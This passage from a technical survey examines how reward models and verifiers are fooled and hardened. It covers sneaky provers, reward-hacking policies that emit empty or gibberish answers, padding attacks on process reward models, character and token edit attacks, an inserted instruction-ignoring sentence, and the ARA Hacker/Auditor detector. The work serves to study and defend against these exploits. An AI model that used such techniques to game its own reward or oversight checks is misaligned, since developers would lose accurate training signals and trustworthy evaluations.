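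Kim and Lee, at the Korean institute KAIST, tried this in 2026. They trained a solver for correctness, froze it, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions. The translator had to keep the solver's answer in the faithful role and argue for a wrong answer in the sneaky role. The solver and translator started from Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier from Qwen2-1.5B. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

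| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Original game, reproduced | 22.3% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |

Kim and Lee reproduced part of the 2024 result with public models. The helpful prover's accuracy again fell during each round, and by the fourth round the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. But Kim and Lee changed the loss, the reinforcement learning algorithm and the reward's scaling, and gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, so the size of the accuracy gap isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

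It is not very impressive that the translator preserved accuracy, because its prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to repeat it. Whether the rewritten solutions are easier to check matters more, and Kim and Lee did not test this with people. In one of their examples, a librarian lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next. After eight rounds, the faithful translator works out 42 and 126 and then states the total, 168. The sneaky version is almost the same but ends with 126. The faithful solution is shorter than before, but it leaves out the addition, which is the one step that separates the right answer from the wrong one.

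Newer reasoning models show a weaker and less regular trade-off. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave much smaller models parts of the reasoning from 12 open models and measured how often the smaller models could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning (correlation −0.39), though 12 models is a small sample. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last for usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, among the four most accurate, ranked first, so a highly accurate model can still write reasoning that is useful to weaker ones.

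### What the answer key provides

With an answer key in place of Adv-RM's second reward model, a solution with the wrong answer counts as wrong even if every available reward model gives it a high score. The search can therefore find mistakes that reward models share, and retraining can correct them.

The key also helps when the sneaky prover accidentally solves a problem correctly. The solution is labeled correct, so the verifier learns nothing false from it. REFORM labels an answer by the policy that wrote it, so it would count the same solution as bad. Some of ChatGPT's synthetic problems may have wrong answers in the key, but Kirchner and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between verifiers trained on synthetic and on real problems.

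An answer key that covers only final answers doesn't show whether the reasoning is sound, and checking each step requires another source of labels. Developers also have less need for a learned verifier where a key exists, because they can reward correct answers directly, as the baseline did. The verifier is more useful after training, on problems whose answers nobody has yet worked out.

### Answers without a key

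Kirchner and colleagues describe their method as general, provided there is a finite set of final answers. An explanation of why leaves change colour in autumn has no final answer to compare with a key. Many different explanations are good, and their quality varies by degrees. A sneaky prover could be told to write a bad one, but rewarding it would require a reliable way to check that the explanation was bad. Having people check would bring back the cost of labelling, while a second model may share the first one's errors.

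One way around this is to train a verifier where answer keys exist and hope it also works where they don't. Kirchner and colleagues used a single data set, so they could not test this, though they expect more varied training data would help. Results from Roytburg and colleagues suggest one obstacle. On competition mathematics, small models were better at detecting errors in reasoning that had also been more useful to them. On graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. They attribute the difference to factual knowledge, since a small model can recheck a calculation from the text in front of it but can't verify a chemistry fact it doesn't know.

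Ordinary reward models don't seem to solve this problem either. Roytburg and colleagues scored the reasoning with two public reward models. Among correct solutions, the scores were almost unrelated to how much the reasoning helped a weaker model. A policy trained on those scores would have little incentive to make its reasoning easier to check.

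## Training a checker of reasoning steps against an error-writing model

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so it can penalise faulty reasoning even when the final answer is right. Training one requires examples of wrong steps, and a key of final answers doesn't identify them. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a generator to turn correct steps into wrong ones while the reward model learned to catch them. Maths solvers scored about 2 percentage points higher when this reward model checked their work than when the strongest rival did. That result doesn't show how well the reward model would resist a policy trained to exploit it, and experiments with other verifiers show that accuracy on a fixed test isn't enough to establish such resistance.

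### From step scores to a reward

A process reward model reads the question and the solution so far and scores the latest step, often by estimating the probability that it is correct. To train a policy or compare whole solutions, developers have to combine the step scores into one number, and each method has a different weakness.

Taking the average rewards padding. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r̄, adding m steps with an average score of ū changes the overall average by

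$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar u - \bar r)$$

When a solution's score is the average of its step scores, adding trivial steps can raise it without fixing any mistakes. For example, adding four trivial steps that average 0.9 to four steps that average 0.5 raises the score to 0.7. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, found this flaw in Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an open process reward model. They gave correct solutions a wrong final answer and added steps presented as checks of that answer, which raised the average score by up to 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. Extra steps can't raise a solution's lowest step score, and when they scored solutions by their lowest step instead, they found one successful edit instead of 44.

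A policy can exploit the minimum score by writing no mathematics. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy on the minimum score from the same Qwen model. Within about 100 steps, the reward reached its maximum while accuracy fell to zero. The policy wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which contains no mistake. With another open reward model, from Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never passed 4%. These were hard competition problems that the policy could hardly ever solve, so it had little chance of earning the reward with correct solutions.

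### Why fixed sets of wrong steps fall short

Labelling steps by hand is expensive because someone who can follow the mathematics has to read every one. Cheaper methods infer a step's quality from whether solutions containing it reach the right answer, so they can miss mistakes that leave the answer unchanged. In one example, a solver evaluates (x⁵ − 1)/(x − 1) at x = 1 by cancelling x − 1, which divides by zero. A reward model trained with ReST-MCTS, which generates training data by searching through possible solutions, accepted the step.

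A checker trained on a fixed set of mistakes also falls behind as the solver improves, because the solver's errors become harder to spot, according to the summary published with *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* at ICML 2026.

### The two players' rewards

The generator and the reward model both start from Llama-3.1-8B. The generator receives a correct step from a worked solution in MATH, a set of competition problems, and rewrites it. The reward model then judges whether the new step is correct. Unlike OpenAI's sneaky prover, which wrote whole solutions, the generator changes one step at a time.

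| Rewritten step | Reward model's verdict | Generator's reward | Reward model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | 1 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

If the reward model accepts an obvious slip 10% of the time and a subtle error 60% of the time, the generator's expected reward is 0.1 for the slip and 0.6 for the subtle error, so training moves it towards subtle errors. The generator gets no reward for a correct step that the reward model wrongly rejects, so the search doesn't cover that kind of mistake.

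One problem involves a die with faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all odd faces double, and if it is even, all even faces halve. The task is to find the probability of rolling a 2 on the second roll. After 500 training steps, the generator miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000, it correctly calculated the probability as 2/6 in the odd case and 1/6 in the even case, but then weighted the two cases equally and got 1/4. The even case is twice as likely, so the correct answer is 2/9.

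### Deciding whether a rewritten step is wrong

Juneja and colleagues use a program, rather than a person or a language model, to label the rewritten steps. It first discards rewrites that are identical to the original or too far from it. For example, a rewrite must be between half and twice as long as the original and share most of its wording. The program then looks for errors by comparing the formulas in the two versions, symbolically and by substituting numbers. It also checks for illegal operations, theorems applied where their conditions don't hold, inconsistent units and variables whose role has changed.

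As printed, the rule seems to count a step as wrong only if it fails every check. An ordinary arithmetic slip misuses no theorem and has consistent units, so it would never count as wrong. Presumably one failed check is enough in practice.

That looser rule can mislabel correct steps, because a rewrite can change the formula and still be correct. If the original step gives the chance of an odd roll as 1/3 and the rewrite gives the chance of an even roll as 2/3, both are true, but the formulas don't match. The reward model could then learn to reject correct steps. Juneja and colleagues don't report how often people agree with the program's labels.

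### What the equilibrium proof covers

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Juneja and colleagues prove that their game has at least one. The proof relies on steps having a maximum length, which makes the number of possible steps finite, and on payoffs changing continuously with the players' probabilities. The reward model may still make many mistakes at an equilibrium.

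They also argue that training converges exponentially fast to a unique equilibrium. To show this, they add a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, to each player's payoff. These terms make each payoff strongly concave in the player's own policy, so each player has a single best response to the other. From this they infer that the game as a whole is strongly monotone, which their convergence theorem requires.

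That inference has a gap, because monotonicity also depends on how each player's gradient changes with the other player's policy. In a zero-sum game these cross-effects cancel. Here the two rewards sum to 0, 1, 0 and −2 in the four cases, so the added terms, each with a weight of only 0.01, would have to outweigh whatever doesn't cancel. In addition, the theorem concerns probabilities, whereas training adjusts a neural network's parameters. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that gradient training may not find an equilibrium and don't claim to have found one.

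They also rely on the added terms to keep the generator from repeating a single trick. In theory, these terms leave every possible step with some probability, but that probability can be too small to prevent almost complete repetition. Suppose two steps are equally likely under the starting model, but one always fools the reward model and the other never does. With both weights at 0.01, the optimal policy makes the successful step e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times as likely as the other.

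### Keeping the training stable

The generator and the reward model take turns training, each making five updates while the other stays frozen. Half of the reward model's training examples are original correct steps. The rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the reward model can still detect old errors.

Two players that each follow their own gradient can circle without settling. Juneja and colleagues therefore combine PPO with optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA). With z for both players' weights, F for their gradients and η for the learning rate, the update is

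$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\,\big(2F(z_t) - F(z_{t-1})\big)$$

This is an ordinary update plus a correction for how much the gradient has changed since the previous one, which damps the circling.

With GPT-OSS-20B as the solver, removing either OGDA or the entropy bonus erased the method's advantage over the ReST-MCTS reward model, which has no adversary. The full method averaged 84.7% accuracy over three benchmarks, compared with 81.3% for ReST-MCTS. Accuracy fell to 80.4% without the entropy bonus and to 78.7% without OGDA.

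### Effect on the solvers' answers

In the main test, the solver could sample each step up to five times while a reward model supervised. The table shows the published scores, in per cent, averaged over five mathematics and science benchmarks. The prompting column gives the score for the better of two methods in which the solver evaluates its own work.

| Solver | Prompting | ReST-MCTS | Adversarial training |
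|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.9 | 80.7 | 83.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.6 | 80.3 | 83.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 80.7 | 79.9 | 81.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 52.9 |

The average gain over ReST-MCTS is 2.3 points, although the paper claims 3.4. Its printed averages don't match its scores. The paper's claim that reward models trained on fixed data can become harmful with larger solvers depends on its printed average of 72.6% for ReST-MCTS with Gemma-3-27B.

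The adversarially trained reward model outperformed ReST-MCTS on unfamiliar problems. On MATH500, which resembles the training data, it scored almost a point lower on average, but on OlympiadBench it scored 5.2 points higher. On SciBench, a set of university science problems, it beat ReST-MCTS by 1.2 to 1.7 points, but Gemma-3-12B scored higher with prompting alone. Training took 72 GPU-hours, compared with 60 for ReST-MCTS.

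Juneja and colleagues also adapted Adv-RM to score steps. With that version, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 76.1% and Gemma-3-27B 59.9%, well below ReST-MCTS. Adapting Adv-RM required changing both the task and the training data, so these figures are weak evidence about the original method.

The paper reports that its reward model detected errors with the highest accuracy, precision and recall of the models compared, when tested on part of PRM800K, a set of reasoning steps labelled by people. The model often missed errors in which a theorem was applied where its conditions don't hold. In one case it accepted an argument that the sum of (−1)^⌊√n⌋/√n converges because its signs alternate. The signs actually come in runs, and each run contributes about 2 in absolute value, so the series diverges. The paper's comment on the example wrongly calls the series conditionally convergent, which shows that such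 steps are hard even for people to label.

Juneja and colleagues also used the step scores as a reward for training Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on MATH500 reached 86.8%, compared with 83.0% using the ReST-MCTS reward model and 80.0% when only the final answer earned a reward. These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether the step scores alone would be a safe reward, because the training also rewarded correct final answers, which limits how much a policy can gain by fooling the reward model. Juneja and colleagues also summed the scores over all steps, which favours longer solutions even more than averaging does.

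Shihab and Afrin tested resistance directly by fine-tuning the Qwen reward model on padded solutions and attacking it again. On 54 problems not used in the fine-tuning, the number with a successful attack fell from eight to between two and four, but the largest increase in score fell only from 0.333 to about 0.2. Retraining on randomly chosen attacks worked as well as retraining on attacks from a more elaborate search, though all the attacks in both sets were edits of a few predefined types.

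### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Developers training models on mathematics often use a program to compare each final answer with a reference. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that such programs almost never accept a wrong answer but reject about 14% of correct ones, such as 45° when the reference is π/4. They therefore had a language model with 1.5 billion parameters recheck the rejected answers. It recognised 49% of the correct ones, and its precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was 68%. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 62% and 73%.

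They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with each version and had GPT-4o grade samples of its answers as a stand-in for the truth. With the original verifier, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades. The policy's benchmark accuracy peaked at 57.3%, compared with 55.0% when it was trained with the program alone.

With the fine-tuned verifier, the reward rose sharply after about 450 iterations, while GPT-4o's grades fell steeply and accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish. Even the best checkpoint reached only 55.6% accuracy.

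Testing the verifier on deliberately bad answers would not have reliably predicted whether the policy would exploit it in training. Fine-tuning the verifier raised the success rate of misleading opening phrases from 21.7% to 35.0% but lowered the success rate of gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%, even though gibberish was one of the tricks the policy later used. The original verifier also failed many of these tests, yet it held up in training. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to find the original verifier's flaws.

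The most robust verifier was xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Its training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. In the experiments at Meta and Yale, judges without reasoning were the easiest to exploit, but they graded open-ended answers, while xVerify only has to compare a short answer with a reference. xVerify was also more accurate than the fine-tuned verifier, so a verifier can be both accurate and robust.

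### Which verifier errors do the damage

GPT-4o can make mistakes too, so *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program computes the true reward exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks a software agent's request according to ten features, such as the tool it wants to use. The policy explains each decision by citing the features responsible. The program can check all 124,416 possible requests and find every smallest set of features that settles a decision. The true reward combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of a smallest sufficient set that the explanation cites.

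The researchers made seven kinds of faulty verifier and measured each one's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps against each verifier. The true reward started at 0.73. Ranges cover two runs.

| Verifier | Selection error | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.84–0.91 |
| Checks only that the cited features suffice | 0.21 | 0.64–0.67 |
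| Measures recall only | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.14 | 0.65–0.68 |
| Can't tell some related features apart | 0.03 | 0.81–0.84 |
| Has one rule missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.84–0.88 |
| LLM judge | 0.09 | 0.87 |

Three kinds of error did clear damage, and a fourth did little or none:

- **Padding.** The verifiers that ignored precision rewarded unnecessary citations. If three features settle a decision and the policy cites eight, including those three, the set is sufficient and gets full marks. Its precision is 3/8 and its recall 1, so the true reward is only 0.55.
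- **Starvation.** The policy nearly always stated the right decision, so the verifier that checked nothing else gave all its explanations the same score. In 137 of the 150 steps there was no difference to learn from.
- **Dilution.** Random misreadings weakened the learning signal. This verifier's scores understated the policy's true quality, while the padding verifiers reported near-perfect scores.
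- **Little or no harm.** The last three verifiers in the table often gave wrong scores but mostly ranked explanations correctly.

The direction of the errors mattered as well. Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if it scores explanations too high on average and pessimistic if it scores them too low. With s for the selection error and u for the share of steps that produced an update, the loss of true reward roughly followed

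$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

with β = 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. An optimistic verifier can reward a bad habit that the policy is able to adopt, while a pessimistic one mainly wastes good examples. In a second implementation the values were 0.57 and 0.18, so the order held but the size of the damage did not. The verifier that checked only sufficiency did harm in all ten repeat runs, by more than two standard errors in seven. No policy had more than about 4 billion parameters.

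A process reward model makes an optimistic error when it accepts a wrong step. In the game designed by Juneja and colleagues, the generator earns a positive reward only when this happens. If the result carries over to mathematics, their search targets the more damaging kind of error. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring selection error before training, but that requires examples whose true quality the developer already knows. For steps in a mathematical solution, the measurement would be only as good as the available step labels.

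## Does training against one kind of attack protect against others?

Training a reward model against one kind of small text edit also makes it harder to fool with other small edits, but it protects much less reliably against inserted sentences. The main evidence comes from *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, in which Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin at the University of Waterloo trained reward models against one kind of altered text at a time and then attacked each model in four ways. Combining several kinds of training gave broader protection, but nothing they tried stopped every attack. Bukharin and colleagues, by contrast, attacked their retrained reward models only with Adv-RM's own search.

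### Attacks that start from an existing answer

Tamber and colleagues took 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one chosen and three rejected answers. They used only prompts on which all their reward models scored the chosen answer highest. Three of their attacks edit a rejected answer until it outscores the chosen one. These attacks don't need a judge to check that the edited answer is still bad, because garbling a bad answer rarely makes it good.

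- **Simple edits** insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- **Token swaps** use the reward model's gradients to estimate which replacement token would raise the score most. The technique is called HotFlip, and it requires access to the model's weights.
- **Language-model substitutions** replace words with others that a small language model, ModernBERT, predicts for the same place. The result is usually more readable than the text from the other two attacks.

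Each attack keeps 16 versions of the answer, makes 16 variants of each, and carries the best-scoring 16 into the next step. It can run for 512 steps, enough for the reward model to score about 131,000 variants of a single answer. TextFooler, the synonym attack that rarely succeeded in the Adv-RM experiments, searches far less and tries to preserve the answer's meaning.

The fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a chosen answer and succeeds if the answer's score rises at all. In one example, adding a sentence about ignoring instructions in front of a refusal raised the refusal's score. Success rates for this attack aren't comparable with those of the other three attacks, because the altered answer doesn't have to outscore another answer.

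### A penalty for scoring the altered answer higher

To train against simple edits, token swaps or insertions, the researchers make one alteration to every answer in a training batch. They then add a squared hinge penalty to the usual loss. With ỹ for the altered version of answer y, and w for the weight of the penalty, the total is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{BT}} + w\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\; r(x,\tilde y) - r(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

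Suppose an answer scores 1.0. If swapping two letters raises the score to 1.5, the penalty before weighting is 0.25, and if it raises the score to 3.0, the penalty is 4. If the swap lowers the score to 0.4, there is no penalty.

The penalty disappears once the altered answer no longer outscores the original, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss on an adversarial pair keeps falling as the original's score rises further above the altered answer's. A wrong label therefore does less damage under the penalty. If an edit happens to improve an answer, for example by deleting a repeated word, the penalty pushes the reward model only towards scoring the two versions equally.

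Two other kinds of training work differently. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Projected gradient descent (PGD) shifts these numbers slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, and the reward model trains on both the original and the shifted version. With e for the embeddings and δ for the shift, training minimises

$$L(e) + L(e+\delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

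The limit ε keeps the shift small. The shifted embeddings usually don't correspond to any real text, so this method needs no altered answers.

In paraphrase training, another language model rewords each answer, and the loss penalises the squared difference between the scores of the original and the reworded version. Unlike the hinge penalty, this penalty also applies when the reworded version scores lower.

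The combined method applies PGD to the whole batch and, for each answer, randomly picks a simple edit, a token swap or an insertion. It omits paraphrasing, which had helped little. The method alters answers during ordinary training, so it doesn't need to train an adversarial policy. Training a combined reward model with 3 billion parameters took about 9 hours on four Nvidia H100 processors, or 36 processor-hours. One Adv-RM search takes 192 processor-hours, though on older hardware and with a larger model.

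### What carried over to other attacks

The table gives attack success rates (%) for reward models built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For each method, the researchers chose a medium strength based on the lowest loss on held-out preference pairs.

| Training | Simple edits | Token swaps | Language-model substitutions | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
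| Simple edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| Token swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Embeddings (PGD) | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 |
| Insertions | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.23 |
| Combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

Training on token swaps protected against simple edits almost as well as training on simple edits did, but transfer in the other direction was weaker. Tamber and colleagues also trained each kind of model at three strengths and measured whether stronger training forced the attacker to make more edits. For training on simple edits, the rank correlation between training strength and the number of edits was 0.92 against simple edits, 0.86 against token swaps and 0.67 against language-model substitutions. For PGD training, the correlations were 0.40, 0.35 and 0.17, and for paraphrase training they were close to zero.

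PGD training did not reliably protect against insertions. At medium strength it lowered their success rate from 2.33% to 1.99%, but at low and high strength the rate rose to about 4%. This is probably because PGD moves each token's embedding a short distance without changing the number of tokens, while an inserted sentence adds tokens. Training on insertions nearly eliminated successful insertions and also gave some protection against edits.

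That last result did not hold for rerankers, models that sort search results by relevance. Training them on insertions made simple edits slightly more successful, so the pattern of transfer in one type of scoring model doesn't necessarily apply to another.

Language-model substitutions still worked 97% of the time against the combined model. Some of these successes may reflect real improvements to the text. In one published example, the rejected answer is a guide to building a generator of racial slurs. After 195 substitutions, its last paragraph states that such content is illegal. The guide's first five steps remain, so the answer is still worse than the refusal it outscored, but it deserves a higher score than before. In other answers, a new word might correct a factual mistake.

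The strength of the training mattered as well as the variety of attacks used in it. Token-swap training alone, at its highest strength, reduced the success rates of the three editing attacks to 30.3%, 42.0% and 89.7%, all lower than with the combined method at medium strength. The combined method worked better against insertions, which succeeded 1.04% of the time after token-swap training. The paper has no attack results for the combined method at high strength, so it's unclear how much of the remaining weakness stronger training would remove.

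None of these training methods reduced ordinary accuracy much. Averaged over RewardBench 2 and a set of human preferences, accuracy was 63.3% with ordinary training, 62.9% with the combined method and 62.8% with the strongest token-swap training. For reward models with 8 billion parameters, the combined method at medium strength raised the average from 66.9% to 67.8%.

A reward model can also be fairly robust without adversarial training. Tamber and colleagues attacked three versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on 26 million preference pairs. Against the 3-billion-parameter version, simple edits succeeded 57.3% of the time and token swaps 68.3%, close to the figures for the combined method. The larger 8-billion-parameter version was much easier to fool, with success rates of 84.0% and 88.0% for the same attacks, so greater size didn't bring greater robustness.

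### Why the number of edits matters

A success rate near 100% can hide an improvement in the reward model, because it doesn't reflect how many edits the attack needed. Suppose the model scores the chosen answer 3 points above the rejected one, and each possible edit changes the rejected answer's score by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. An attacker who tries 256 edits at each step and keeps the best one gains about 0.28 points per step, and so closes the gap in 11 steps. If training halves the effect of every edit, the attack still succeeds but takes 22 steps.

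The published averages count a failed attack as 512 edits. Removing the failures gives the average for successful attacks alone, shown in the last two columns.

| Attack | Ordinary, all attempts | Combined, all attempts | Ordinary, successes | Combined, successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | 98 | 276 | 68 | 135 |
| Token swaps | 94 | 272 | 73 | 141 |
| Language-model substitutions | 49 | 83 | 46 | 70 |

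Combined training prevented about a third of the attacks that used simple edits and token swaps, and those that still succeeded needed about twice as many edits. Attacks that used language-model substitutions succeeded about as often as before but needed about 50% more edits.

A defence can also look better than it is when the attacker's search budget is small. Tamber and colleagues found this in a retriever, a model that finds passages relevant to a search query. With a search of up to 128 steps, strong training on simple edits cut the success rate of those edits from 72.2% to 9.3%. With the full search of up to 512 steps, the rate fell only from 99.7% to 78.0%.

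Long attacks still work, perhaps because training makes only one edit to each answer, while an attack can make hundreds. If no single edit to any text could raise the score, a long series of edits couldn't raise it either. But the reward model learns this rule from ordinary answers with one edit, and a long attack soon reaches text far more garbled than anything in training.

### Policies trained with the combined reward models

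Tamber and colleagues also trained policies against their reward models, because a policy in RLHF doesn't find mistakes through long strings of edits. Both the policy and the reward model started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers tried KL penalty coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02 and trained for one pass through the prompts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then compared the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts from two public benchmarks, with each pair presented in both orders, and scored each comparison from −2 to 2.

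The table compares each policy with the starting model, using the combined method at medium strength.

| Reward model | KL coefficient | Wins | Ties | Losses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 55.5% | 5.3% | 39.2% | 0.29 |
| Combined | 0.01 | 57.5% | 4.1% | 38.4% | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 52.5% | 7.3% | 40.3% | 0.21 |
| Combined | 0.02 | 55.4% | 7.2% | 37.4% | 0.32 |

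When the judge compared the policies directly at the lower KL penalty, the one trained with the combined reward model won 46.3% of the time and lost 42.6%, with 11.1% ties. At the higher penalty, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. Both differences are statistically significant but small, with average scores of 0.07 and 0.10. The significance test accounts for variation between prompts but not between training runs.

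The policies trained with combined reward models also stayed closer to the starting model, as measured by KL divergence per token. This doesn't prove that they hacked the reward less, since a policy would also drift less if it had less reward to gain. But reduced drift alone doesn't seem to explain the better answers. Doubling the KL penalty with the ordinary reward model lowered the average score from 0.29 to 0.21, while the combined reward model both improved the answers and reduced drift.

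The policy trained with the ordinary reward model still beat the starting model at the end of training, so the experiment doesn't show whether combined training would prevent a severe collapse. The attack results come from reward models with 3 billion parameters, while these comparisons use models with 8 billion. The researchers reused the training strengths from the smaller model but did not publish attack success rates for the larger one.

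No experiment compares these reward models with Adv-RM's. Adv-RM writes whole new answers, and a reward model that has learned to ignore a misplaced letter may still overrate them. One flaw Adv-RM found is that answers repeating the prompt get high scores. Tamber and colleagues tried a similar attack, inserting the search query into an irrelevant passage, but they tried it only on search models, so this overlap is also untested.

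### Larger gains from paraphrase training in *reWordBench*

Paraphrase training had looked more promising a year earlier. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues at Meta and MIT built *reWordBench* by applying 28 fixed transformations to the answer pairs in RewardBench. Some add quotation marks, typos or a meaningless web address. Others are specific to a subject, such as labelling every line of a correct program "bad" and every line of a faulty one "good". The transformations should not change which answer ranks higher, so the benchmark measures how far they lower a reward model's accuracy.

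The transformations often lowered accuracy by a large amount. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the chosen answer always has its final result in a box, while the rejected answer has it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%, which suggests that it relied partly on the format. The reward model that ranked highest on the original pairs no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 transformations.

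To reduce this sensitivity, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on human ratings and added a penalty for scoring a paraphrase differently. With s for the human rating, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2\Big]$$

They set α to 10. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the transformations.

| Category | Ordinary, original | Ordinary, transformed | Paraphrase-trained, original | Paraphrase-trained, transformed |
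|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The paper's main example is hard chat, where the drop in accuracy from original to transformed pairs shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points. But roughly half of this improvement comes from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original pairs. In the safety category, the drop shrank even though accuracy on the transformed pairs got worse. Accuracy on the transformed pairs did rise in the other three categories, but by a more modest 3 to 4 points.

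The benefit extended beyond paraphrases. On hard chat, the loss of accuracy under paraphrasing hardly changed, but the loss under the other transformations fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points. Adding the paraphrases to the training data with the original ratings helped less, so the penalty on score differences itself contributed to the improvement.

Wu and colleagues then used the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, and fine-tuned a policy on answers picked this way. LLM judges preferred the results to those from an ordinary reward model, with a win rate of up to 59%. Among answers of nearly equal length, win rates ranged from 47% to 58%, depending on the judge and the setting. Each figure comes from only 100 to 250 pairs, so the advantage is uncertain.

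### Consistency and resistance to search

The two studies reach different conclusions about paraphrase training partly because they measure different things. *reWordBench* makes the same kind of change to both answers, without looking at the reward model's scores, and reports average accuracy. Tamber and colleagues change one answer and use the scores to choose the most damaging edits. In the invented example above, the effects of the random edits average out to zero, so they would rarely reverse a 3-point lead, but an attacker who can choose among 256 edits at each step still reverses it in 11 steps.

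Policy training, like search, is guided by the reward model's scores, so RLHF seems to require resistance to search more than consistency. Consistency matters more when a developer uses the reward model to evaluate answers that weren't written to exploit it. Wu and colleagues expected attacks tailored to a particular reward model to do more damage than their fixed transformations.

*JevAdvBench* (2026), which tested models that make decisions instead of scoring answers, supports the distinction. The model that was most consistent under harmless rewrites still lost 45.5% of its correct decisions to attacks developed on a different model. Other work relies on consistency when testing reward models. For example, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses *reWordBench* to compare its own training method with ordinary training and RRM. That comparison can't show how well any of the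 three would withstand a search for bad answers that score well.

Differences in training strength may also explain part of the disagreement. Tamber and colleagues gave the paraphrase penalty a weight of about 0.001 at medium strength, while Wu and colleagues used 10 in *reWordBench*. The weights aren't directly comparable, because the two studies use different losses and score scales. But Tamber's group chose a weight that kept the loss on ordinary pairs low, while Wu's group accepted a fall of 2 to 6 points in ordinary accuracy. The strongest setting Tamber's group tried was only twice the medium one, so a much heavier penalty might have resisted the attacks better.

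## A trained detector instead of a retrained reward model

Adv-RM, REFORM and the robust training at Waterloo all correct a reward model by retraining it. Beigi and colleagues, at UC Davis, Virginia Tech and Meta, instead leave the reward model unchanged and train a separate detector of exploitation, called the Auditor. Their method, Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), cuts the reward for answers that the Auditor flags. In their experiments, this reduced sycophancy and cheating on programming tests more than retraining did, with a smaller loss of helpfulness. However, the Auditor stays frozen during RLHF, so a policy could learn exploits that the Auditor misses.

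### What the Auditor learns from

ARA starts with a game between two models. The Hacker is an adversarial policy that begins as a copy of the starting model and writes answers with high scores. The Auditor, a small network of 25 to 50 million parameters, estimates the probability, A, that an answer is genuinely good rather than just high-scoring. Its input is the reward model's activations rather than the answer's text. These are the 4,096 numbers the reward model computes just before its last layer turns them into a score. Two answers with the same score can have very different activations, so the activations give the Auditor more information than the score alone would.

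The examples of good answers are the chosen answers in the preference data, which Beigi and colleagues also check against a separate measure of success for each task. The examples of exploitation come from the Hacker. Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are simply good, so the researchers filter them. Let h be the activations for an answer, and let w, l and h as subscripts mark the chosen answer, the rejected answer and the Hacker's answer to the same prompt. The filter compares two directions, from the rejected answer to the chosen one and from the rejected answer to the Hacker's:

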